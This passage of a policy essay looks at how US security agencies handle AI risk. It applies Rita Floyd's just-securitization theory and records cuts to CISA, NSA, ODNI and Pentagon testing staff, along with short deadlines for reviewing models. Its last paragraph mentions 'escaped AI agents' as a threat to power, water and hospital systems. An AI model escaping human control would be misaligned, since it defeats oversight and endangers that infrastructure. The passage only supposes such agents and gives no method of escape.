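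Securitization theory describes how people come to treat something as a threat to survival. It does not settle whether they are right, and some threats justify emergency measures. Rita Floyd, a political scientist, argues in *The Morality of Security* (2019) that securitization can be just if the threat is real and the response does less harm than it prevents, and that officials should end it once the threat has passed. The first condition is hard to apply to a catastrophe whose odds nobody knows. An expiry date on each emergency power would help, since officials would have to justify renewing it with newer evidence.

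### Staff and budgets

Apart from these conflicts, some agencies don't have enough people to do the work. The Brennan Center reported in June 2026 that the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and cut the agency's staff by a third. The White House wanted to cut a further $700 million from CISA, about a quarter of its budget and 70 times the annual funding Congress gives the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

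The NSA has largely escaped steep cuts but not political interference. Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and the Brennan Center calls this part of a politically motivated purge of the agency's leadership. The Treasury leads the work on repairing software flaws. It knows banks' security problems well, but the center believes it lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response to AI. The center often criticizes the administration, though the staff cuts are documented.

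Other cuts affected people whose work relates to low-likelihood risks. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced she would shrink her office by more than 40 percent. She closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the intelligence community's long-range forecasts. Three months earlier Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons roughly in half, to about 46 people. That office might have been a good model for testing AI, because it did not buy the weapons it tested.

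Short deadlines make the shortage worse. An earlier draft of the June order gave the government 90 days to review a model, but the final version allows at most 30. If a proper review takes 900 days of specialist work, meeting the shorter deadline requires thirty people instead of ten. Rushed testers who feared missing something might designate every model they could not clear in time, or they might rely on the developer's own results.

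The cuts affect the six tasks unevenly. The NSA can probably still test models for hacking ability, one of the tasks security agencies have a better claim to own. The shortage is worse at CISA, whose work includes helping power companies, water plants and hospitals repair their systems. Those repairs would be worth making against either Chinese spies or escaped AI agents.
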